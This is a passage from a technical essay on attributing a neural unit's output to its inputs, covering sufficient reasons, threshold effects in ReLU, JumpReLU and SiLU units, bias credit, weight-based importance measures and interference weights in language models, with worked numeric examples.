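Researchers in formal explanation have made the idea behind SUBSET more precise. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) study "sufficient reasons" for a model's output in one case. A sufficient reason is a set of inputs whose values guarantee the output, whatever values the other inputs take. It is minimal if dropping any input from the set makes it insufficient.

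This definition also explains why a unit is inactive. In case B, x₂ = 0 is a sufficient reason by itself, because the pre-activation can then be at most −1, and it is the only minimal one. The weighted term for x₂ is zero in case B, so it doesn't show that x₂ kept the unit off, and ablation showed this only by comparison with case A. With this definition, one only needs to know which values the inputs can take.

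Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, contrast sufficient reasons with contrastive reasons, which are sets of inputs that can change the output if their values change. In case A, the two kinds of reason are reversed between the two units:

| Unit | Minimal sufficient reasons | Minimal contrastive reasons |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, threshold 6 | {x₁, x₂} | {x₁}, {x₂} |
| Step, threshold 2 | {x₁}, {x₂} | {x₁, x₂} |

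*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) similarly distinguishes between AND gates, OR gates and "ADDER" gates, in which the inputs' effects add up. The distinction matters when testing whether a proposed circuit has left anything out. One test is to remove the circuit and see how much the rest of the model can still do. If the circuit includes only one input of an OR gate, the other input still works after the removal, which reveals the omission. With an AND gate, removing one input disables the gate, so the test can't show that the other is missing.

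For a single unit, minimal sufficient reasons are easy to find. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, start from the pre-activation z of an active unit. For each input, let δᵢ be the most that changing it could lower z. A set S is sufficient if the inputs outside it can't use up the margin:

z − (sum of δᵢ over the inputs outside S) > 0

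In case A, z is 2 and the values of δ are 5 for x₁, 4 for x₂ and 0 for x₃, which is already at its most harmful value. Leaving x₃ out of S would not reduce z, but leaving out either x₁ or x₂ would reduce it by more than 2. The minimal set is therefore {x₁, x₂}.

To find a smallest set in general, one adds inputs to S in order of δ, largest first, until the condition holds. This works because replacing any member of a sufficient set with an input that has a larger δ leaves the set sufficient. The slowest step is sorting the inputs, which takes time roughly proportional to n log n, so finding one set is much faster than SUBSET's search for all of them.

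Marques-Silva and colleagues can also list all the minimal sets, with only a short delay between sets. They did this for 94,174 cases from 37 datasets, and listing the sets never took more than 12 seconds. Cases had about 29,000 sets on average, and some reached the limit of a million at which the listing stopped. Showing someone only one set could therefore be as misleading as showing a single score. Marques-Silva and colleagues suggest counting how often each input appears in the minimal sets, which again gives each input a score.

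For deeper networks, the calculations become much harder. Barceló and colleagues compare a perceptron, which is a single step unit, with a network of several ReLU layers:

| Task | Perceptron | Multilayer ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether a set is sufficient | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Find the smallest change that alters the output | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Find a smallest sufficient set | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
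| Count the combinations that activate the output | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A polynomial-time method is one whose work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Researchers know of no such method for the other entries, and they believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are even harder than NP-complete ones. Explaining a unit by its immediate inputs is therefore practical, but explaining it by the original data several layers below may not be. The last row affects voting power even for a single unit, because an input's power depends on how many combinations of the other inputs activate the unit with it and how many do so without it. When there are many inputs, one can estimate an input's power by sampling.

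A necessary condition is easier to check. One reverses the condition and checks whether the unit can still be active. *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification* (2025) proves that this takes very little memory for a perceptron. In the example, setting x₁ to 0 keeps the pre-activation at or below −2, so x₁ = 1 is necessary. In the step unit, neither x₁ = 1 nor x₂ = 1 is necessary.

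Sufficient reasons also depend on the range of each input. The example assumes inputs of 0 or 1, and Marques-Silva and colleagues require upper and lower bounds for continuous inputs. A transcoder feature's activation has no obvious upper bound. If an earlier feature has a negative weight and could take any positive value, a large enough value would always turn the unit off, so every sufficient reason for the unit being active would have to include that feature.

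Bassan and colleagues describe a common criticism that strict guarantees like this one make explanations too large or uninformative. A looser standard requires only that the output stay the same with some probability, such as 80%, when the other inputs vary as they normally do. Under that standard, if each input is independently 1 in 80% of cases, x₁ = 1 alone counts as a reason the example unit is active.

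This flexibility makes minimal sets harder to find. Fixing another input can lower the probability, for example if its value in this case makes the output less likely. As a result, finding a minimal set is NP-hard even for decision trees. Bassan and colleagues prove that fixing more inputs never lowers the probability when it is averaged over all cases. For a fixed dataset, they can therefore find a minimal set in polynomial time even for neural networks, but that set describes the model's general behaviour rather than a single case.

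### Combinations that one unit cannot detect

Not every list of sufficient sets can belong to a single unit. Suppose a unit has four inputs, A, B, C and D. If it is active when only A and B are 1 and when only C and D are 1, it must also be active for A and C alone or for B and D alone. The weights of {A, B} and {C, D} each add up to more than the threshold, so all four weights add up to more than twice the threshold. The pairs {A, C} and {B, D} use the same four weights, so at least one of them must also exceed the threshold.

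Ameisen and colleagues call the general version of this the parallelogram constraint. It is the reason, mentioned earlier, why a single unit can't detect in one step that two numbers sum to 5. Let u(p) be what the first number p adds to the pre-activation, and v(q) what the second number q adds:

z(p, q) = u(p) + v(q) + b

Then

z(1, 4) + z(2, 3) = u(1) + v(4) + u(2) + v(3) + 2b = z(1, 3) + z(2, 4)

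If both terms on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be too, so the unit is also active for a pair with the wrong sum. The same argument applies to a JumpReLU with any threshold θ, because two pre-activations above θ add up to more than 2θ.

The constraint applies to one step of computation, and a second layer can get around it. One unit can detect that the first number ends in 6 and the second ends in 9, since this is an AND of two inputs. A later unit can then detect a sum ending in 5 as an OR of ten such units, one for each pair of last digits that gives a 5.

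Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to do something similar when it calculates 36 + 59. Its intermediate features for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" feed features for sums ending in 5. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the intermediate features' activations, the model's answers spread over a range of about 5. Reversing the features for "ends in 6" earlier in the model suppressed the intermediate features, and the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed correct because a separate group of features estimates the sum's size.

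## How the threshold should affect an input's credit

If a ReLU unit stays active however its inputs change, the first three views give nearly the same result. Whether one reads off terms, reruns the unit or divides up the activation, an input's contribution is its weight times the difference between its value and some comparison value. The views give different results when the unit is off, or when changing an input moves the unit across the threshold.

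### Units that are off

In case B, the derivative of the activation with respect to every input is zero, yet raising x₂ to 1 would bring the activation to 2. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) uses the unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) to show that integrated gradients can fail in the same way. When both inputs are 0, the pre-activation is −2 and both derivatives are zero, although raising x₁ to 2.1 would turn the unit on. If the baseline sets both inputs to −1, the pre-activation along the path is −4 + 2α, where α goes from 0 to 1. It never rises above −2, so the unit stays off along the whole path and both inputs get zero credit.

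A supporter of completeness can reply that zero is a reasonable answer. The activation is 0 both at the baseline and in case B, so there is no difference to explain. Asking what kept a unit off requires a baseline at which it is on. If case A is the baseline for case B, the path crosses the threshold halfway, and x₂ gets a credit of −2. This reply seems right, but it only helps people who already know which comparison to make.

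Pramanik and colleagues propose a different remedy, for scoring the tokens of a prompt. They add the curvature, which measures how fast the derivatives change around the case, to the shift in the model's predictions when they mask the token. They then multiply the sum by a measure of how much information attention carries from that token to the predicted one. Curvature can't help with their own ReLU example, because where the function is flat, its slope and curvature are both zero. They also mention the softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), a smooth relative of the ReLU. Its slope and curvature both approach zero when z is far below zero, and at z = −10 both are about 0.00005. Masking does better, but only for inputs that are present. In case B, setting x₂ to zero changes nothing, because it is already zero.

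The weighted terms are still available when the unit is off, and they can show whether another input is suppressing it. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and x₃ is 4. The terms are 5, 4 and −4, the bias is −6, and z = −1. Removing x₃ would raise the activation to 3, so x₃ is suppressing the unit. In case B, removing x₃ would only raise z to −1, so the unit is off mainly because x₂ is missing.

*DifFRACT* draws the same distinction for image-generating models. Its graphs contain suppressor features, whose negative edges inhibit a competing concept. Switching a picture from one concept to another requires weakening these suppressors as well as changing the features for the concept that is present.

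Suppression also matters in language models. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, and Ameisen and colleagues report that features for known entities and questions with known answers suppress them. When the model invents an answer, part of the reason may be that something suppressed the "can't answer" features when they should have been active. An attribution graph omits this by default because it includes only active features.

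The edge formula does not require leaving out inactive features. An edge is a term in the target's pre-activation, which exists whether or not the target is active, so anyone who suspects that a particular inactive feature matters can add it to the graph. But it is hard to know which of tens of millions of features to add. Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing a prompt about a known person (Michael Jordan) with one about an invented name ("Michael Batkin") and looking at features active in at least one of the two. They expect many analyses to need such pairs. However, choosing a pair requires a hypothesis, and part of the appeal of attribution graphs is that they let people explore without one.

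They also suggest a search that needs no hypothesis: ablate active features and look for inactive ones that are "one ablation away" from firing. For direct effects, the edges already contain the answer. Removing a source raises the target's pre-activation by the size of its negative edge, so a target is one ablation away if

z − (its most negative edge) > θ

When x₃ is 4, this gives −1 + 4 = 3, which is above the example unit's threshold of 0. In case B it gives −2 + 1 = −1, which is below it. The search would therefore find suppressed units but miss those that are off because an input is absent. A contrasting case is still necessary for these.

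### Flat stretches along a path

A derivative can also be zero because a function has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues argue against plain derivatives with the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). As x rises from 0 to 2, f rises from 0 to 1 but levels off at x = 1, where the ReLU switches off, so the derivative at x = 2 is zero. This is another case in which an inactive unit matters. Integrated gradients gives x the full credit of 1 because the path from 0 to 2 includes the stretch where f was rising.

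Some researchers think the path should avoid flat stretches altogether. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) discusses this saturation as a problem for path integrals in general, and *EAP-GP* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) examines it inside language models. *EAP-GP* builds on edge attribution patching (EAP), which applies the derivative shortcut to the connections between a model's attention heads and MLP layers. A later version of EAP, called EAP-IG, averages the derivative over several points on the straight line between a component's activations in two contrasting cases.

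For one connection in GPT-2 small on the name task, Zhang and colleagues found that the derivative was close to zero in the first and last fifths of that line. With only five steps, a good part of the calculation goes into places where nothing happens. They blame the straight line, which ignores how the model behaves, and propose a path that adapts to it:

1. Start from the component's activation in the original case.
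2. Find the direction in which a small change would most quickly bring the model's output towards its output with the activation from the other case.
3. Move in that direction, dividing by the length of the gradient so that a small gradient doesn't mean a small step.
4. After k steps, average the derivative over the points visited and multiply by the difference between the two activations.

The method takes about five times as long as EAP-IG (232.5 seconds against 49.7 on the name task) because finding each point requires extra passes through the model. It produces more faithful circuits in Zhang and colleagues' tests, though using more than five steps can make the results worse. They suggest this happens partly because the gradient shrinks near the end of the path, so dividing by the gradient's length amplifies noise.

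Their diagnosis combines two complaints, which the example unit helps to separate. The first is that sampling too few points on the path makes the estimated contributions add up to the wrong total. Taking more steps along the same straight line fixes this.

Flat stretches lower the score even when the sampling is perfect. This is the second complaint, but completeness requires it. In case A, the contribution of x₁ is 1.25 instead of 5 because the activation did not respond to x₁ over three quarters of the path. If every point fell in the active part, the contributions would be 5, 4 and −1, which add up to 8, four times the activation. A true path method multiplies each derivative by the step taken at that point, so the total is correct on any path. Zhang and colleagues multiply the average derivative by the whole difference, so their scores need not add up to the activation.

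That is a reasonable sacrifice if the aim is to rank connections rather than divide up an amount. Even then, the flat stretch does not change the ranking of one unit's inputs, because it shrinks all their contributions by the same factor. It matters when comparing connections into different units, because a long flat stretch can make a connection look weak even if its unit responds strongly once the unit is on.

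### Jumps

With a JumpReLU, even the smallest term can decide the whole activation. Keep the example's weights and bias, but let the unit pass on z only when z is above 2.5. In case A, z is 2, so the activation is now 0. Removing x₃ raises z to 3 and the activation from 0 to 3. The methods give very different accounts of case A:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted terms | 5 | 4 | −1 |
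| Effect of removing the input | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value, zero baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

The Shapley value gives x₃ the most credit because it includes the order in which x₁ and x₂ turn the unit on and x₃ then turns it off. x₃ is also decisive in the fourth view. If the inputs are 0 or 1, x₃ = 1 alone keeps the unit off, because z can't exceed 2. Only the weighted terms make x₃ look minor, because they don't account for the margin.

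When the unit is on, integrated gradients misses the jump at the threshold, as noted earlier. For example, when x₁ = x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0, the activation is 3. On the path from zero, z = 9α − 6, and the unit switches on when α reaches about 0.944. The derivatives are 5 and 4 for the remaining 0.056 of the path, so integrated gradients gives x₁ a credit of about 0.28 and x₂ about 0.22. These sum to 0.5 rather than 3 because the integral includes the climb from 2.5 to 3 but not the jump from 0 to 2.5.

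Sundararajan and colleagues state completeness for functions that are differentiable almost everywhere and, according to a footnote, continuous. A JumpReLU meets the first condition but not the second. The share of the activation that derivatives miss can vary by layer. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) plots the jump levels that the Gemma Scope autoencoders learned for Gemma 2 2B, and they seem to rise from layer to layer. A higher level means a larger jump, so derivatives would miss a larger share in later layers unless typical activations grow as well.

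One can credit the jump separately. *Generalized Integrated Gradients* (Merrill, Ward and colleagues, 2019) does this for credit-scoring models that combine neural networks with decision trees, whose outputs move in steps. It splits the function along the path into a continuous part and a part that only jumps. It applies integrated gradients to the continuous part. For the other part, it replaces the jump with steeper and steeper slopes and takes the limit. If the jump occurs when a single input passes some value, that input gets all the credit for the jump.

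A unit's threshold usually depends on several inputs, and Merrill and colleagues say their proof doesn't cover this case. They informally suggest assigning credit in the direction perpendicular to the boundary. In the example, that direction is (5, 4, −1), so x₃ would get part of the credit for the jump even though it stayed at 0. This would violate one of their own axioms, which forbids giving credit to an input that doesn't change.

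They also warn that different sequences of slopes can lead to different answers. This matters less for a single unit, because integrated gradients gives the same contributions as the Rescale rule if each approximation is a continuous function of z, as an earlier section showed. In the limit, the jump of 2.5 therefore splits in proportion to the terms, giving 1.39 to x₁ and 1.11 to x₂. Adding each input's share of the climb brings the totals to 1.67 and 1.33, which sum to 3.

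People who train JumpReLU units face the same missing derivative. A tiny change in the threshold θ almost never switches a unit on or off in any of the sampled cases, so the loss appears not to depend on θ. Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that the average loss over all possible cases does change smoothly, since moving θ always switches some of them. They estimate that change from the cases whose pre-activation is close to θ. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) describes the technique as smearing the jump over a small interval.

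Smearing works for training because it averages over many cases, but it is a poor way to assign credit in a single case, because the result depends on the interval we choose and the case gives us no basis for choosing one. If we spread the jump of 2.5 evenly over pre-activations from 1.5 to 3.5, case A falls on the slope and the derivatives are 6.25, 5 and −1.25, but if we spread it from 2.25 to 2.75, case A falls outside the slope and the derivatives are all zero.

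### Smooth and gated units

A SiLU has no flat region or jump, but its slope is negative when z is below about −1.28. In case B, where z = −2, the slope is about −0.09. The derivatives for the three inputs are therefore −0.45, −0.36 and 0.09, each with the opposite sign to the input's weight.

In relevance patching (RelP), Rezaei Jafari and colleagues avoid this by treating σ(z) in the SiLU's formula, z σ(z), as a constant fixed at its current value. This makes the unit linear, with a slope of σ(−2), or about +0.12. The inputs' coefficients are then 0.60, 0.48 and −0.12, all opposite in sign to those from the true derivative. RelP's slope and the true derivative have opposite signs whenever z is below −1.28.

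Freezing the slope is useful because it makes the terms sum to the activation. In case B, the frozen terms are 0.60 for x₁, 0 for x₂, −0.12 for x₃ and −0.72 for the bias, which sum to the activation of −0.24. With the true derivative, the terms sum to +0.18. Because the SiLU is zero at zero, the frozen slope is also the average slope between z = 0 and the actual z, so the rule is the Rescale rule with a baseline at which the pre-activation is 0. The activation is lower at z = −2 than at z = 0, so the average slope is positive even though the curve slopes downward at −2.

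Neither slope gets the sign right for every change to case B:

| Change | True change in activation | Predicted by the derivative | Predicted by the frozen slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ from 1 to 0 | +0.23 | +0.45 | −0.60 |
| x₂ from 0 to 1 | +2.00 | −0.36 | +0.48 |
| x₃ from 1 to 0 | −0.03 | −0.09 | +0.12 |

The derivative correctly predicts the effect of removing inputs that are present, which keeps the pre-activation in or near the region where the SiLU decreases. The frozen slope correctly predicts the direction of the change that turns the unit on, but less than a quarter of its size. There is a reason to prefer freezing when looking for what would switch a unit on, but the derivative is the better choice for studying small changes to a mostly inactive unit.

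Gated neurons need a further rule because they multiply two sums. Suppose the gate's sum is 2 and the other sum is −3, as in the earlier example, so the activation is about −5.3. Without either factor, the activation would be zero, so one could credit each with the full −5.3. Multiplying each factor by its derivative does this, and the credits total −10.6, twice the activation. The half rule halves the derivative at every such product, so each factor gets −2.6. An input that feeds both sums gets some credit through each.

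Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use both rules in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* to trace circuits through individual MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. They change only the backward pass, so the rules affect the inputs' credit but not the neurons' activations.

The half rule isn't arbitrary, because it agrees with integrated gradients and the Shapley value for a product with a baseline of zero. But it isn't the only rule that preserves the total. An attention head also multiplies two things that depend on the inputs, an attention weight and the information it carries, and RelP freezes the attention weight and gives all the credit to the information. Doing the same in a gated neuron would mean freezing the gate and giving the other sum the full −5.3, which would also preserve the total. The choice depends on whether one thinks of the gate as a signal, which deserves half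 the credit, or as a switch, which deserves none.

### Credit for the bias

In case A, the bias lowers the pre-activation by 6, more than any input raises it. Researchers have dealt with this in three ways.

One can give the bias its own share of the credit. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) analyses a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that includes the bias in the denominator. The share of x₁ is then 2 × 5/(5 + 4 − 1 − 6) = 5, and the bias gets −6. As noted earlier, each input's share equals the input multiplied by its derivative, and Shrikumar and colleagues showed that this equivalence holds for whole networks of piecewise linear units.

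FullGrad, a method by Srinivas and Fleuret, extends this to whole networks. *LibraGrad* (2024) describes it as multiplying each input by its derivative and doing the same for the bias terms of every layer. In a ReLU network, these products add up exactly to the output, with no baseline. But according to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the practical version loses this property because it drops the biases of the fully connected layers and enlarges the maps from deeper layers to image size.

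The bias is a constant, but it affects the activation only when the unit is on, which depends on the inputs. Giving the bias a separate entry is therefore not a neutral choice. With FullGrad, the example unit's bias gets −6 in case A and 0 in case B, and the cases differ only in x₂.

The same thing happens on a larger scale in deep networks. Once we know which ReLU units are on, the output is a linear function of the image plus a constant that collects the effects of the active units' biases. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* reports that this constant alone lets a model classify more than 30% of the CIFAR-100 test images correctly, while guessing among the 100 classes would give about 1%. This is possible because the constant changes with the image, which determines which units are active. Listing the constant as a separate entry therefore credits the biases with information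 that comes from the image.

This is a reason to pass the bias's credit back to the inputs. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) mentions a method that does so layer by layer. The trouble is that there are many ways to divide −6 among three inputs:

| Treatment of the bias in case A | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own entry | 5 | 4 | −1 | −6 |
| Divided equally | 3 | 2 | −3 | – |
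| In proportion to the terms | 1.25 | 1.00 | −0.25 | – |
| In proportion to the terms' absolute sizes | 2.0 | 1.6 | −1.6 | – |

Every row sums to 2. The third gives the same result as the Rescale rule with a baseline of zero, which is a point in its favour. Oddly, though, it moves x₃ up from −1 to −0.25, because the term for x₃ is negative and so gets a negative share of a negative bias. The other two ways of dividing the bias make x₃'s credit more negative, and they assign it a share of a threshold that it did nothing to help the unit reach.

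The remaining option is to account for the bias through the baseline. The bias is the same at the baseline as in the case being explained, so if the unit is on in both, the bias cancels out of the difference in activation. With the earlier baseline of 0.8 for each input, the bias appears only in the baseline activation of 0.4. If the unit is off at the baseline, the bias still receives no credit of its own, but it changes the total divided among the inputs. Changing the bias from −6 to −4 would double the activation in case A and, with a baseline of zero, double every input's contribution.

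Absorption also keeps an input's credit from depending on the scale used to record it. In the earlier example, recording x₂ one higher moved 4 points of credit from the bias to x₂. Absorption prevents this only if the baseline moves with the scale. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* notes that the results of methods with a reference point depend on the reference chosen.

The question partly disappears for transcoder features, because a JumpReLU can have a threshold without subtracting anything. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives a general formula with a separate number for each of the two jobs of a ReLU's bias. Writing s for the weighted sum without the bias, and leaving out an overall scale, the activation is

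a = s − d if s > t, and 0 otherwise

Here t is the level at which the unit switches on, and d is the origin from which its activation is measured. The ReLU version of the example has t = d = 6. The JumpReLU version with a level of 2.5 has t = 8.5 and d = 6, so its jump is t − d = 2.5. The transcoder features of Ameisen and colleagues have no bias, so d = 0 and there is no deduction to divide among the inputs. The level t still determines whether the unit is on, but it has no term in the weighted sum. Comparing an input's term with the margin shows how close that input came to determining whether the unit was on.

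## Whether a connection's weight shows its influence in general

A weighted term describes one case, because it multiplies a weight by the input's value in that case. The weight stays the same once training ends. If weights alone showed how much each input matters, one description of a network would cover every case, including untested ones.

In the example unit, raising x₁ by 1 always raises the pre-activation by 5. But the weight doesn't measure how often x₁ is active, or how often the unit is close enough to its threshold for an increase of 5 to matter.

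### Measures that use only weights

Scientists who use small networks to analyse data have long ranked input variables by their weights. Mendez, Broadhurst and Reinke (2020), in *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks*, set out two such measures for a network with one hidden layer. Let wᵢⱼ be the weight from input i to hidden unit j, and vⱼ the weight from that unit to the output. Olden's measure, also called the connection weight approach, multiplies the two weights on each route and adds up the products:

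Oᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ

Garson's measure takes absolute values and works out each input's share at each hidden unit:

Gᵢ = Σⱼ ( |wᵢⱼvⱼ| / Σₖ |wₖⱼvⱼ| )

In this version of Garson's measure, vⱼ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels out. As a result, a hidden unit that barely affects the output counts as much as one that controls it.

Suppose the example unit feeds an output with a weight of 1, and a second ReLU unit, with input weights 5, −4 and 1 and no bias, feeds the same output with a weight of −1. Garson's measure gives x₁, x₂ and x₃ shares of 50%, 40% and 10%. Olden's gives them 0, 8 and −2. The value for x₁ is 0 because its two routes to the output cancel.

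If the hidden units were linear, Olden's scores would be exactly right. With thresholds, x₁'s effects through the two units cancel only when both units are on, as in case A. When x₁ is the only active input, the example unit is off and the second unit's activation is 5, so x₁ lowers the output by 5 despite its score of zero.

*An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance* (Olden, Joy and Death, 2004) tested the measures on simulated data with known variable importance. The average similarity between the true and estimated rankings was 0.92 for Olden's measure and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the others. Garson's measure, the one ecologists used most, did worst. This is good evidence for keeping the weights' signs, but it concerns rankings over a whole dataset and doesn't show that a variable has the same effect in every case.

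The documentation of an R package on CRAN, R's main software archive, also states that Garson's measure can't show the direction of an effect and that Olden's scores are not comparable between models. Garson's measure is still in use. *A novel MOF-based electrochemical sensor for simultaneous quantification of nitrophenols* applies it to a network that estimates a chemical's concentration from two electric currents. In the first three hidden units listed, the products of the weights are all positive for one current and all negative for the other, a difference in sign that Garson's measure does not show.

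### Many connections through few dimensions

In a language model, most connections between units are the virtual weights described earlier. If a source s writes the vector dₛ to the residual stream and a target t reads the stream with the vector eₜ, the virtual weight is the dot product of the two vectors:

Vₛₜ = dₛ · eₜ

If the source writes at several layers before the target, dₛ is the sum of those writes. Vₛₜ is the same in every case, unlike the part of an attribution-graph edge that passes through attention, so it is the natural candidate for a connection's strength in general.

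All the sources and targets share one stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are units, so a signal meant for one target also reaches others. Suppose five units must each pass a signal to a partner in a later layer, through a stream with only two dimensions. The best arrangement spreads their directions evenly, like the corners of a pentagon. If each partner reads along its source's direction and all the vectors have length 1, a virtual weight is the cosine of the angle between two directions. Each unit then has a weight of 1 to its partner, 0.31 to the partners of its two neighbours, and −0.81 to the other two partners, so 20 of the 25 weights are side effects.

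A threshold can hide these side effects. With a bias of −0.31, a single active source switches on only its own partner, whose activation is 0.69. But if both neighbours of an inactive source are active, the inactive source's partner gets 0.31 + 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.31 and wrongly switches on. The arrangement works well only when few units are active at once.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such side effects interference weights. Their note is informal, and they ask readers to treat its claims with low confidence. They found the pentagon in one of their toy models. Their main model compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and is then meant to recover each feature, so only 100 of its 10,000 virtual weights have a purpose.

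They define interference in two ways. In the first, it is the difference between a weight's actual and ideal values, so a single weight can be partly real and partly interference. In the second, a weight is interference if removing it doesn't raise the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's outputs are. The studies below use the second definition.

When Olah and colleagues retrained the toy model from a different random start, the useful weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in the two models were unrelated. The useful weights were also larger than the interference weights. In a more complicated version, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, the two kinds of weight were similar in size, so discarding small weights wouldn't isolate the useful ones. Olah and colleagues had seen the same overlap in a real language model, in the output weights of a feature for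 base64 text (a way of encoding data as letters and digits).

Interference weights are still part of the model. If two units are never active together in ordinary text but an unusual input activates both, the weight between them takes effect. One hypothesis is that this helps explain adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. Olah and colleagues would still like to set these weights aside when explaining what a model learned to do.

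### Correcting weights for how often units are active together

Testing how each virtual weight affects the loss is far too slow for a model with millions of features. A cheaper correction is to multiply each weight by a statistic about its two units. The team that built the attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku used two versions, expected residual attribution (ERA) and target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

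ERAₛₜ = Vₛₜ · E[aₛ · 1(aₜ > 0)]

TWERAₛₜ = Vₛₜ · E[aₛaₜ] / E[aₜ]

E is an average over many cases, and 1(aₜ > 0) equals 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. ERA, which Dunefsky and colleagues also computed, is the source's average contribution through the stream, counting only cases when the target is active. TWERA gives more weight to cases when the target is strongly active, because a feature's weak activations often come from a mixture of things.

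Here are both scores for the example unit, assuming as before that each input is independently 1 in 80% of cases. The lower rows change the weight of x₃ to −4, so that x₃ always turns the unit off:

| Weight of x₃ | Score | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | ERA | 3.20 | 2.56 | −0.51 |
| −1 | TWERA | 5.00 | 4.00 | −0.73 |
| −4 | ERA | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0 |
| −4 | TWERA | 5.00 | 4.00 | 0 |

Making x₃ stronger reduces its score to zero. It now turns off a unit that would otherwise be on in about half of all cases, but neither formula counts this effect because x₃ and the unit are never active together.

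The team acknowledged that TWERA handles inhibition badly. They also found that some extremely small virtual weights had high TWERA scores, so the score depends heavily on co-activation statistics and does much more than filter out large interference weights. Two features that are often active together can get a high score even if one hardly affects the other.

The correction still made connections easier to understand. For a feature that promotes names of games, many of the largest virtual weights led to apparently unrelated features. Sorting by TWERA removed many of these and kept sensible ones, such as a feature for ultimate frisbee. In the toy model, Olah and colleagues compared scores of this kind with the weights' actual effects on the loss. The scores looked much more promising when judged by the share of the total benefit they captured than by the number of useful weights they found,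 because useful weights vary widely in importance.

### A transformer small enough to test

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference in a real but very small transformer, with one layer, 2.9 million parameters and a 256-dimensional residual stream. The model has no normalization, so every route through the stream is a fixed product of matrices. They replaced its MLP layer with 4,096 transcoder features plus an error term, then computed every virtual weight between the parts of the resulting model.

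The model knows 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions in the text, which makes 5,120 possible sources at the start. At the end are 4,096 logits, the scores that the model turns into probabilities for the next token. Four attention heads multiply the number of routes:

| Connection | Virtual weights (millions) |
|---|---|
| Current token or position to logit | 21.0 |
| Current token or position to feature | 21.0 |
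| Feature to logit | 16.8 |
| Attended token or position to logit, through each head | 83.9 |
| Attended token or position to feature, through each head | 83.9 |
| Pairs of tokens or positions that set each head's attention | 104.9 |

There are about 331 million weights in total, more than a hundred times the number of parameters. Training can't adjust so many weights independently, so improving one will usually change others as well.

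Turner and colleagues score each weight in two ways. Effectiveness is the size of its effect on the model's output probabilities, whether good or bad. For a weight w from a source with activation s to the logit of token j, it is

effectiveness = ½ w² · E[s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)]

where pⱼ is the probability that the model gives to token j. This approximates the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, between the outputs with and without the weight. The factor pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) is why a large weight can be ineffective. With the same source activation, a weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.5 is almost 280 times as effective as a weight of 3 to a token with a probability of 0.0001.

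For a weight that leads to a feature, they remove its term from the feature's pre-activation, pass the result through the JumpReLU and measure the change in activation. This detects inhibition. If x₃ has a weight of −4 in case A, removing its term raises the example unit's activation from 0 to 3, whereas this case would add nothing to ERA or TWERA.

Helpfulness is the average increase in the loss when one removes the weight. The loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. For a weight to a logit,

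helpfulness = E[log(1 − pⱼ(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw · 1(j is the correct token)]

When w is positive and the source is active, the first part is negative, because removing the weight leaves more probability for the other tokens. The second part is positive but applies only when j is the correct next token. So a positive weight to a token that never comes next can only be harmful.

A large weight can have little influence on the model's output. The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after the token "IN", but the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any logit promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight does little damage because other routes lower the score of "utions" so far that it is almost never a plausible next token. The weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting the weights from "IN"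 by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second.

### A feature whose largest weights cancel

Another feature in this model responds to line breaks, mostly in lists of declarations in programming languages such as Java. Among its weights from tokens and positions, the largest positive ones come from positions, which would suggest that the feature depends on how far into the text a token is. The weight from the line-break token is hard to pick out among many weak positive ones.

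Position has almost no net effect on the feature, even though its direct weights are large. Position also reaches the feature through attention, which nearly cancels the direct effect. When the direct part rises by 1, the attention part falls by about 0.99. Their sum is nearly constant and never exceeds about 30% of the level the feature needs to switch on.

By contrast, the most effective and helpful weights come from the line-break token and from other kinds of whitespace, which have strongly negative weights. Attention supplies the main positive signal when the surrounding text looks like code, and it supplies about as much at a space as at a line break. Because of the negative weights, the feature needs more signal from attention to switch on at a space, so it usually switches on only at line breaks. These weights matter because they change the threshold, just as x₃ raises the level that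 x₁ and x₂ must reach together.

### How many weights matter

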